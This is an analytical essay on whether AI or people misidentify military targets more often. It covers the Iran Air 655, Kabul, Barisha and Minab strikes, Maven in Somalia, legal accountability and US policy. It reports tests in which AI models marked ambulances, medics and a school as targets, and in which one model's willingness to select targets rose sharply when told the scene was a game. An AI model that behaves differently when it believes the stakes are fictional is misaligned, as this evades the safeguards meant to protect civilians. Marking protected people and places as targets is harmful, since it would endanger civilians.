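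This last advantage, that a robot need not protect its own life, bears most directly on misidentification. A soldier at a checkpoint who waits to find out whether an approaching driver is a bomber may die, whereas a robot that waits risks only being destroyed. Schmitt and Schauss reason that an attacker must be more certain when an attack would achieve less. By that reasoning, a robot that would save only itself by firing needs stronger evidence than the soldier does. The advantage disappears if soldiers are standing behind the robot, because waiting would also endanger them. Even without soldiers nearby, the robot's designers would have to program it to wait.

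Arkin also cited a 2006 US Army survey in which about a tenth of the soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating civilians. Most such abuse does not involve mistaking civilians for fighters, so the survey supports his wider case about the laws of war more than a claim about recognition. His proposed design included an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack that broke rules written into it. The governor would depend on the recogniser, because a rule against attacking civilians cannot protect a civilian whom the recogniser has labelled a fighter. Arkin later supported a moratorium on such weapons until they could meet his standard.

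In *Killer robots reconsidered* (2020), Larry Lewis, who led several studies of civilian casualties for the US Defense Department, drew on more than 1,000 incidents in which civilians died. He found two general kinds of mistake. Military personnel either missed signs that civilians were present, or mistook civilians for combatants and deliberately attacked them. He argued that AI could help prevent both. For example, a detector that keeps watching a building might detect a family arriving after the crew has finished its check. In NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023), Lewis said that over 20 years US forces had killed many civilians they wrongly saw as a threat.

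Estimates of how often people misidentify targets depend on who investigates. For a 2021 *New York Times* investigation, the journalist Azmat Khan compared the Pentagon's records of airstrikes in Iraq and Syria with evidence from the strike sites. The military's assessments recorded misidentification in about 4% of cases. At the sites Khan and her colleagues visited, it was a major factor in 17% of incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries.

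Even the higher figure measures only the share of harmful incidents that involved misidentification. It is not an error rate, because it leaves out the correct identifications the same forces made. If 17 of 100 harmful strikes involved a wrong identification, the error rate would be 1.7% for a force that had carried out 1,000 strikes in total and 0.17% for one that had carried out 10,000. Lewis's incidents have the same limitation. They establish that human misidentification is a recurring cause of civilian deaths and that machines could therefore improve on people, but not that machines do.

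Kraus recounts that a member of the Project Maven team, which built military AI, had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011 and believed an algorithm would never have taken that shot. The team member also believed that a machine "can't be worse than a human". The US Air Force's experimental target recogniser performed poorly in 2021, which is evidence against such a general claim.

### Iran Air 655 and the Kabul strike

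On 3 July 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and military jets. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down about seven minutes after takeoff. One operator had picked up a transponder code that he associated with F-14s, which probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. Crew members also reported that the airliner was descending when it was actually climbing.

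The US Navy's investigators concluded that stress may have led the crew to distort the data unconsciously. They discussed "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack fit new evidence to that expectation. Arkin used this case to argue that a robot could avoid such errors. His argument is reasonable for the altitude error, because stress and expectation would not have led software that read the ship's radar data directly to report a climb as a descent.

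The rest of the case is less favourable to machines. A weapon programmed to treat that transponder code as evidence of an F-14 could have made the same association as the operator. Later analysts suggested that the ship's computer had reassigned the airliner's first track number to a distant aircraft that really was descending. If so, a crew member who looked up the old number would have read out the wrong aircraft's altitude, and a fault in the system's design would have led to the human error.

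The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021 happened more slowly. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members at the city's airport, and the US had intelligence reports of another planned attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. A US drone crew followed one for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation, and the Americans mistook the water containers he loaded for explosives. The missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The US Air Force's inspector general blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief. He also found that a child was visible in the video about two minutes before the launch.

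The crew did not have Maven's help. According to Kraus, one Maven team member wrote that the ten civilians would have been alive if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. A reliable detector of people might have drawn attention to the child in time. But a vehicle recogniser would have correctly identified a white Corolla, the detail that made Ahmadi a suspect. The crew needed to know who he was and what was in the containers, and they could not have learned either by recognising the car.

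### Ramos's case for people

Ray Ramos, a US Army officer who led a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, uses his own error to argue the opposite. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes the twentieth hour of a firefight in the mountains of Khowst in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers.

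Ramos accepts that AI might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor data and pointing out contradictions, but he objects to removing the person from the decision entirely. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in controlled airspace, where there are few objects to confuse with a target. A ruined street has burned-out vehicles, fleeing civilians and enemies who hide among them. A child crouching by the road could be playing, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos writes that in such a setting AI "structurally cannot replace what a human can do", because it compares pixels with learned patterns and does not understand what people are doing or why.

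His contrast between the two settings holds for clutter. But Iran Air 655 was flying over the sea, and the Patriot batteries in 2003 were scanning the sky. In both places the sensors detected the aircraft clearly, and the difficulty was establishing whose they were and what they were doing. An empty background helps much more with detecting an aircraft than with determining its allegiance or intent. A busy airspace can also contain hundreds of airliners and no enemy aircraft, so nearly every report of an attacker will be false.

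The word "structurally" implies that better sensors, more training data and larger models would not close the gap. Ramos is replying to people such as Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who, he says, treat the gap as temporary. His examples contain at least two separate problems. First, damaged vehicles and rubble look unlike the training data, though engineers have sometimes reduced errors of this kind by retraining. Second, the image may not contain the information needed to identify the target, which would equally limit a person looking at the same picture.

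A soldier on the street can shout a warning or watch how the neighbours behave, which gives him more evidence than a picture would. He may also recognise a new ruse because he understands why someone would try it. These are advantages over present recognisers, but whether they last depends on whether engineers can build systems that gather and interpret such evidence. Knowing that software computes probabilities is not enough to answer that question or to tell how often the software is wrong.

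Recent tests support Ramos's doubts about current systems more than his claim about a permanent limit. In November 2026 Vals AI, an evaluation company, published tests of 14 general-purpose AI models on about 200 simulated drone views of eastern Ukraine. Some models repeatedly marked ambulances and medics as targets and failed to treat surrendering soldiers and journalists in press vests as protected, according to Albeu's Albanian news report *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*. Vals cautioned that it was not measuring accuracy in real combat, for which these models are too slow.

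The results also depend on whether a model will select a target at all, not only on how well it recognises one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra selected a target in 6% of the drone trials, and in 92% when the testers told it that the scene was a computer game. The pictures were no harder to interpret in the second case, so the 6% figure cannot mean that the model recognised civilians correctly 94% of the time. Soldiers did not take the same test, so there is no human rate for comparison.

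Ramos's case is weak evidence that people judge better than machines. He had experienced soldiers, several sources and the authority to wait, and he still reached the wrong conclusion. The sources may not have been independent, because snipers who have heard that the enemy is approaching are more likely to see enemies. An autonomous weapon given the same reports would probably have fired too. A display of friendly positions might have kept either from firing.

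### Somalia before and after Maven

Individual cases cannot show whether software raises or lowers the number of mistakes overall. In November 2026 the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept tried to find out by comparing American strikes in Somalia before and after the arrival of Project Maven's image recognition. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, relies on Katrina Manson's reporting that the software reached Baledogle Airbase, where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the results for the two years on either side of that date:

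| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The average number of civilian deaths per strike rose from 0.39 to 0.52. If it had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average for about 19.

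The change in the share of strikes that were harmful could be due to chance. The shares in the table correspond to about 9 harmful strikes before and at least 31 after. A simple test that treats the strikes as independent gives a plausible range from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17.

The rules for strikes also changed. Earlier in 2017 President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and the "near certainty" standard for strikes there was loosened. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and US forces made more use of private contractors. The two "before" years therefore include strikes under both the strict and the looser rules, while the "after" period includes only strikes under the looser ones. Comparing the last months of 2017 with 2018 would separate the two changes better, but there would be far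 fewer strikes to compare.

The pace of strikes was rising before the software arrived. Defense One reported in October 2019 that the think tank New America had counted 13 airstrikes and ground raids in 2016, 38 in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 55 so far in 2019. The annual total had nearly tripled by the end of 2017. The software also had little effect at first, because special operators in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it, according to Kraus. Some strikes in the "after" period must therefore have taken place without it.

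Uncertainty about who carried out each strike also affects the figures. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page from 2025, gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths from American actions since 2007. The November analysis gives a minimum of 104 for just four of those years, probably because it includes alleged strikes with weaker evidence of American responsibility. An article on Hiiraan Online had criticised Airwars for attributing other forces' strikes to the United States. Other journalists gathered most of the information on strikes before 2019, so recording practices may differ between those years and from then on.

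Official figures, by contrast, are too low for a meaningful comparison of the two periods. The Intercept (2020) reported that by February 2020 US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian deaths in more than a decade, a woman and a child killed near El Buur in April 2018.

Shabibi found no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that finding, but they cannot show that AI caused any of the additional deaths, and Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot compare strikes with and without the software under the same rules, or rule out that it prevented some deaths while looser rules caused more. The data also combine bystanders killed near a correctly identified fighter with civilians mistaken for fighters, and only the second group died from misidentification.

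According to Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*, Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism used Airwars data to review 884 air operations in four countries and linked the civilian toll to the rules for authorising strikes. Strikes at night and in the early morning also caused especially heavy losses. A former Pentagon official said suspects are easier to find at home at those hours, when their families are there too. A force that strikes at those hours could therefore identify its targets more reliably and still kill more civilians.

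### The van at Barisha

Shabibi also describes a strike in which Maven reportedly played a part. On 26 October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance focused on the compound, but Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Helicopter fire killed two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off the right hand of their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat. He told NPR that they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press.

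US officials concluded in 2020 that the men were enemy combatants who had shown hostile intent by ignoring warning shots. According to a redacted copy of their report, which NPR obtained through a lawsuit, the warning shots landed 15 to 20 metres in front of the van. Even at 15 miles an hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. A pilot had reported secondary explosions, which he took as a sign of weapons on board, but investigators could not establish what the explosions were. An official wrote in an email that nobody had fired from the van, contrary to early claims.

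The Pentagon did not contact Barakat before rejecting his account. An analyst had recommended a top-secret annex of any intelligence that the men were fighters, but US Central Command later said it had no record of one. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, by an Airwars employee, adds that the reviewers treated missing metadata as a reason to doubt photographs of the van, although social media companies routinely remove it. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR's investigation but never released the results.

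If the account of Maven's role is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle that human observers had overlooked. People then decided that it was hostile, with very little time and, on the published record, very little evidence. Barisha should therefore not be counted as a recognition error by the software. The detection may still have contributed to the strike, since without it the commander might not have known about the van in time to attack it. Better detection can lead to a wrong strike when the people who receive the report cannot identify what has been detected. NPR's account of the Pentagon report describes troops watching the van and does not mention Maven, so the claim about the software rests on Manson's book.

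### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The local prosecutor put the death toll at 156, including 120 pupils (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). A wall had for years separated the school from the military compound next to it.

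The official findings remain unpublished. Preliminary findings reported in the press in early March attributed the strike to "outdated" targeting information, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*. The Pentagon began a full inquiry that month and interviewed service members involved in the strike. In July lawmakers demanded the results (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By mid-October officials were saying privately that the investigation had been almost complete for months and that they planned to hold the report until after the November elections. A Pentagon official said publicly that the investigation was still going on.

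The most detailed independent account is a Bloomberg investigation of September 2026, which relied on officials involved in the inquiry. It found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI had contributed to the strike. Some headlines put more of the blame on AI, such as *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), although that article also lists staffing cuts and old intelligence.

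"Over-reliance on AI" could describe several different failures:

- A recogniser labelled the school building as military from its appearance.
- A decision-support system passed on an old database entry that still counted the building as part of the compound.
- Staff assumed that software had checked the target, and left out checks that analysts used to make.

Only the first is a recognition error. The references to outdated information fit the second and third better, since even a perfect image recogniser cannot correct an old record if nobody gives it a recent image. Erfan's summary of Bloomberg describes an AI targeting system doing work that used to take analysts hours, which also fits the third. None of the published accounts establishes that a recogniser mislabelled the school, and NDTV notes that public reporting has not conclusively shown that AI selected it as a target. Hudson's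 commentary *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the Maven Smart System supported almost all US strikes in Iran. That makes it likely that Maven was involved in some way, but a system that supplies maps, data and strike plans can support a strike without identifying the target.

Newer pictures might not have been enough to prevent the error. Vals asked its 14 models to mark military targets on satellite images of Minab from 2024 and 2025, one of which showed a playground with children. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of the standard trials, according to Albeu, while results for other companies' models varied widely. A Bulgarian report, *Цивилни, линейки и училища са военни цели*, includes Anthropic's reply that the test concerned image recognition and not the model's part in any real operation. The test shows that software can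 make this error with up-to-date images, but it is not evidence of what happened in February, when the staff had different information and may have used different software.

### Why there is no fair comparison

Armed forces keep secret most of the records needed to compare human and machine error rates. Outsiders can sometimes establish that a strike hit the wrong people, but rarely which software the staff used, what its output was or whether anyone overruled it. Even a complete list of wrong strikes would not be enough to calculate an error rate, which also requires the number of correct strikes.

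People and machines also do different jobs. A recogniser may categorise every vehicle in a district, while an officer decides only the few cases referred to him, with help from radio intercepts and several colleagues. Comparing the recogniser's false reports per square kilometre with the officer's wrong strikes per year would be meaningless. Bloomberg's 2024 comparison of soldiers with Maven comes closest to testing both on the same task, but it covered only real tanks, so it cannot show who would more often mistake a farm truck for a launcher.

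Nobody counts the errors that people or software prevent. When an analyst rejects a false report, or a detector alerts a crew to a child in time, no strike takes place and no journalist visits the site, so the published cases are mostly failures. During a raid in Somalia, an algorithm spotted someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed, but this became public only because Manson interviewed the people involved.

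The error rate can also fall while the number of errors rises. Suppose a force without software carries out 1,000 strikes, and 2% hit misidentified people. With software, the error rate halves to 1%, but the force carries out 3,000 strikes, so the number of wrong strikes rises from 20 to 30. Supporters of the software could accurately cite the lower rate, and critics the higher number.

### A study that could provide one

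A fair study would begin with one set of cases for both people and machines to judge. An independent team with access to classified archives would collect past target candidates whose true status later became clear. The team would include candidates that nobody attacked, because a set of strikes alone would leave out errors that someone avoided. Each case would contain all the information available at the time, such as video, transponder replies and no-strike lists, but not the decision that followed.

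The team would then assign each case to trained analysts alone, to software alone and to analysts using the software. All three would have the same evidence and time limit, and could answer "not enough information". The team would count civilians or friendly forces wrongly reported as targets separately from real targets missed. Otherwise, a group that rejected everything would seem the most careful. Results for open sea, airspace and close combat would test Ramos's contrast directly. If his structural claim is right, the gap in close combat should remain as models and sensors improve.

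A study comparing how often analysts and software make errors needs many cases if those errors are rare. Suppose analysts wrongly report 5% of harmless candidates as targets and the software 3%. If each group judged different cases, the study would need about 1,500 harmless candidates per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. It would need fewer if every group judged the same cases, but these would have to come from many places and operations, because a model that fails on one case may fail on all similar ones.

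An archive cannot reproduce fear or exhaustion, which are central to Arkin's argument. Live exercises with actors playing civilians and no live weapons could add both. The software could also run during real operations and record its labels without showing them to anyone, so the untested system would put nobody at additional risk. Researchers could then compare the labels with the staff's decisions and later evidence. These records would still be incomplete, because the true status of many candidate targets would never be known.

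To measure the effect on civilians, an armed force would have to introduce the software at its different headquarters in random order while keeping the rules for strikes the same. Unlike the Somalia comparison, this would separate the effect of the software from that of a change in policy. Researchers would record both the number of strikes and the share that went wrong, because faster targeting may lead to more strikes but a lower error rate. They would need investigators from outside the chain of command who could visit the sites and interview survivors to establish who had been hit.

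## Who is responsible for a mistaken strike, and what do the rules require?

Suppose the farm truck in the earlier examples really is carrying irrigation pipe. A recogniser labels it "rocket launcher, 0.8", and a decision-support system puts it at the top of a list of targets. An operator reviews the target for one minute and approves it. The commander on duty authorises the attack, and the missile kills the farmer and his son. It later emerges that the developer's tests had shown that the software sometimes mistook pipes for rocket tubes, and that the defence ministry had bought it anyway.

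All of them contributed to the deaths. Whether a court could hold any of them responsible depends largely on what they intended, what they knew and how careful they were. Negligence means taking less care than a reasonable person in the same position would. Recklessness, which is more serious, means knowingly taking an unjustified risk.

### The operator and the commander

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. A prosecutor would have to prove that the operator knew the truck was civilian. The operator sincerely believed it was a launcher, and under the statute a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required intent. So the charge would probably fail, however careless the operator had been.

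Some courts have accepted less than full intent. In the 2003 case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes doing so recklessly, but not negligently. By that standard, the operator might be guilty of approving the target after noticing farmhands unloading pipe in the video, but would not be guilty merely for working too fast.

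In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Its crew had mistaken the hospital for a building held by the Taliban. The US military disciplined 16 of its personnel but brought no criminal charges, explaining that the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional.

American service members can be tried under military law for lesser offences such as negligent dereliction of duty, which requires no intent to harm anyone. The prosecutor would have to show that the operator had a duty to check the truck and did so less carefully than a reasonable operator would have. The defence would reply that headquarters allowed a minute per target and supplied only the labelled image. If every operator on the shift worked at the same speed, it would be hard to argue that this one acted unreasonably.

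The commander also made a decision, and had a legal duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. Prosecutors who brought a war-crimes charge for that decision would have the same difficulty proving intent. They can also use command responsibility, which makes commanders answerable for crimes by forces under their effective control. Under the Rome Statute, prosecutors must prove that the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The "should have known" standard is close to negligence, so it is easier to prove than intent.

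However, command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. If the operator made an honest mistake, there is no crime for the commander to answer for. The same is true if an autonomous weapon selected the truck, because software cannot commit a crime.

Repeated errors would strengthen the case against the commander. The commander could plausibly claim not to have known about the fault after one strike on a truck full of pipe, but continuing without extra checks after five such strikes, each with a report on file, would look reckless. A commander who knows that an autonomous weapon confuses pipes with launchers and still sends it into a valley full of farm traffic may also be personally responsible for taking that risk.

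The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The new text makes commanders responsible for "priorities, effects, and timing" in their area and for compliance with the law of war, whatever automated tools a force uses. A court would still need proof of fault before convicting anyone.

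### The developer and the ministry

The farmer's family might sue the developer for negligence or for supplying a defective product. They would have to prove that the software had a fault, or that the company failed to warn its customer about one, and that this caused the deaths. The company could point out that the military chose the confidence threshold, retrained the model on its own images and put a person in charge of approval.

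American law gives military contractors further protection. Under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a contractor can avoid liability for a design fault if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The ministry's decision to buy the software would help the company's defence if the developer had reported the errors with pipes, but the defence would fail if the developer had hidden the test results.

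A claim may still fail because the strike took place in combat. Families of passengers on Iran Air 655 sued the United States and companies that had helped build the Vincennes's Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected their claims in 1992 because American law bars such suits against the government over combat activities in wartime, and the court extended that protection to the companies.

Prosecuting the developer would be harder still. Under the Rome Statute, a person who assists a war crime is generally liable only if they acted for the purpose of facilitating it, and a company that sells faulty software usually has no such purpose.

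The ministry's main legal duty came earlier, under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires states that have joined it to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. To show fault, an investigator would need evidence that officials skipped this review, or approved the software for farmland despite tests showing it was unsuitable.

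A prosecution of officials for fielding faulty software may fail because the decision was spread over several years and offices. One official may have written the requirement, another accepted the test report and a third approved the deployment, and each could claim to have relied reasonably on the others. Officials may also have avoided learning about the errors. KJZZ reported that in the US Government Accountability Office's survey of ten Pentagon AI projects, three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Without monitoring, an office collects little evidence of its software's mistakes, so prosecutors would struggle to prove that anyone there knew about them.

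### The state

International law also makes the state responsible. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and requires it to pay compensation for violations "if the case demands". Nobody has to identify a guilty individual or prove criminal intent. The farmer's government could argue that the attacking state broke the duty to verify its target, whether the main fault lay with the operator, the commander or the ministry.

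A claimant would still have to prove a violation. If the attacking force took every feasible precaution and reached a reasonable but wrong conclusion, it may not have broken any rule. A state that approved a target after one minute, when a drone could have circled for another ten, would have a weaker defence.

Enforcement is a bigger obstacle. A victim's family usually cannot take a foreign state to an international court and depends on its own government to bring a claim. In 1989, Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over Flight 655. The two governments settled in 1996, so the court never decided whether the attack was lawful. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability.

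### The responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher, argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that sufficiently autonomous weapons would leave nobody who could fairly take the blame. His argument has four steps:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths of civilians.
2. If a weapon chooses its own targets in ways that its programmers and commanders can neither predict nor control, it is unfair to blame them for its choices.
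3. The machine cannot take the blame either, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can meaningfully punish it.
4. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon.

When nobody can be blamed for a mistaken strike, philosophers call it a "responsibility gap", a term that Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for machines that learn. The second step of Sparrow's argument is the most disputed, because a commander who cannot predict which truck a weapon will hit may still know that it will hit some harmless ones. Similarly, someone who releases a dangerous dog in a playground can expect it to bite a child without knowing which one. On this view, the commander is responsible for accepting the risk. Sparrow's argument is more persuasive if the weapon passed realistic tests and then failed in a way that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

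Sparrow was also writing about machines far more independent than the recogniser in the farm truck case. The operator who approved the target in that case had one minute and no independent evidence, so even if there is no gap in responsibility, the operator might take more than a fair share of the blame.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human can absorb the blame despite having had little control, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which public accounts focused on the operators, and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which they focused on the pilots.

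Her description partly fits the first death of a pedestrian struck by a self-driving test car. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the software had repeatedly switched its classification of Herzberg between vehicle, bicycle and other object, and they also found failings in Uber's oversight. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The charge had some basis, because the driver had been looking at a phone, but only the driver was prosecuted for a failure to which software and management had also contributed.

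In the farm truck case, a disciplinary board might punish the operator for approving too quickly and leave the one-minute limit in place. The next operator would then probably make the same mistake.

### Is weak investigation the real problem?

Another reply to Sparrow is that mistaken strikes often went unpunished long before machines could choose targets. The Pentagon disciplined nobody for the 2021 drone strike in Kabul. Azmat Khan saw no finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action in the Pentagon records she examined. People made the decisions in those cases, so machine autonomy cannot explain the lack of consequences.

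Better investigation could establish negligence that would otherwise go undetected and help a state correct the procedures behind an error. But criminal liability would still require intent, so a thorough inquiry into a terrible mistake could conclude that no one had committed a crime.

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons even when no individual has committed a crime. Families could then receive compensation without investigators having to blame the operator, programmer or commander. It might also give states a financial reason to buy better software. But the proposal does not satisfy Sparrow's first condition if that requires an individual to blame, and a rich state might treat the payments as a routine expense.

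Software could make a mistaken strike easier to investigate than those at Kunduz and Kabul were. A person's memory of a decision fades, but an engineer can reproduce a model's score by running the same image through it again, provided the force has kept both.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 is the most detailed American policy on autonomous weapons. Its central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a human decision about each target. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for not clarifying the phrase when it revised the directive that year.

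A commander can exercise judgement before the weapon is activated, by choosing the area, the hours and the type of target. An officer who sends an autonomous weapon into a valley for 30 minutes to attack rocket launchers may have satisfied the directive without seeing the farm truck. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

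The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They must verify, among other things, that realistic tests have accounted for enemy countermeasures, that operators can understand the controls, and that somebody will monitor for changes in the environment or the data. A weapon that cannot complete its attack within the intended time and area must stop or ask the operator for further input. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially.

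Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and other equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The directive says that anyone who authorises or operates these weapons must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war. It sets no penalties and no maximum error rate. It calls for reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", and explains that this does not require minimising the risk by never attacking.

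The update that President Trump ordered in June 2026 was due by 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by late November. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), does not say whether the human-judgement clause should change. It calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command. Its section on accountability covers censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance but does not mention mistaken strikes.

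Removing the clause would have diplomatic consequences. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" had been central to the American position in UN talks. The revised targeting doctrine anticipates less human involvement. NDTV reports that the doctrine envisages systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and suggests that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

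### Bills and laws in Congress

Congress has mostly asked the Pentagon to report on autonomous weapons and left it to decide how to use them. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 requires the department to notify Congress when it changes Directive 3000.09, and the 2025 act requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Another authorisation provision, listed in the AGORA database as *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, covers notification when the department waives the directive's requirements. These provisions can alert lawmakers to a risky weapon, but they do not require a person to approve each attack.

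Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March 2026. It would go further by barring the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, and from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or to launch nuclear weapons. The one-minute approval of the farm truck would probably satisfy the first limit, because a person authorised the attack.

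The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027. Its prospects may then improve, because Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in the November elections and will control the defence committees. President Trump could still veto it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 was partly about who sets the limits when the law does not. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on keeping exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

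In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the Pentagon's demand. He argued that current AI systems were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement, but would not let any company dictate the terms on which it made operational decisions.

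Both sides said they wanted people involved, but they disagreed about whether a supplier could enforce it. The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and military commanders, unlike a software company, answer to the public. Anthropic argues that a use can be lawful without being reliable. No American law bans fully autonomous weapons, so a promise to use Claude only lawfully would not rule them out.

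The parties may have meant different things by the term. Tan called the lack of an agreed meaning of "autonomous weapons" a critical gap in the Pentagon's effort to bring AI into its weapons. Directive 3000.09 has no category called "fully autonomous".

Anthropic went to court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. The June memorandum later strengthened the government's position. It instructs agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, reads the memorandum as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is a little narrower, because it requires repeated conduct and allows temporary exceptions.

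The dispute also affects the developer's share of responsibility. If a company warns that its model is unsuitable for a task and the government overrides the warning, the government should bear more of the blame for a later error.

Anthropic's exception would not have prevented the farm truck strike. Katrina Manson told Hendrix that US forces were using Claude in the Maven Smart System during the Iran war. The Pentagon describes its targeting tools as support for human decisions, and a contract that bans only fully autonomous weapons does not prohibit that use.

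### The Red Cross's proposed limits

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and would also prohibit the use of autonomous weapons against people.

The treaty would restrict all other autonomous weapons. Possible restrictions include:

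- attacking only objects that are military by nature
- limiting the time, area and scale of an operation
- using the weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects
- keeping a person able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

The Red Cross's first restriction would bar an autonomous weapon from attacking the farm truck, because a flatbed truck is not military by nature. This would hold even if the weapon's software classified the truck's load as rockets with complete confidence. The drawback is that the weapon also could not attack a real launcher built on a civilian truck until a person took over.

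### The UN talks

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

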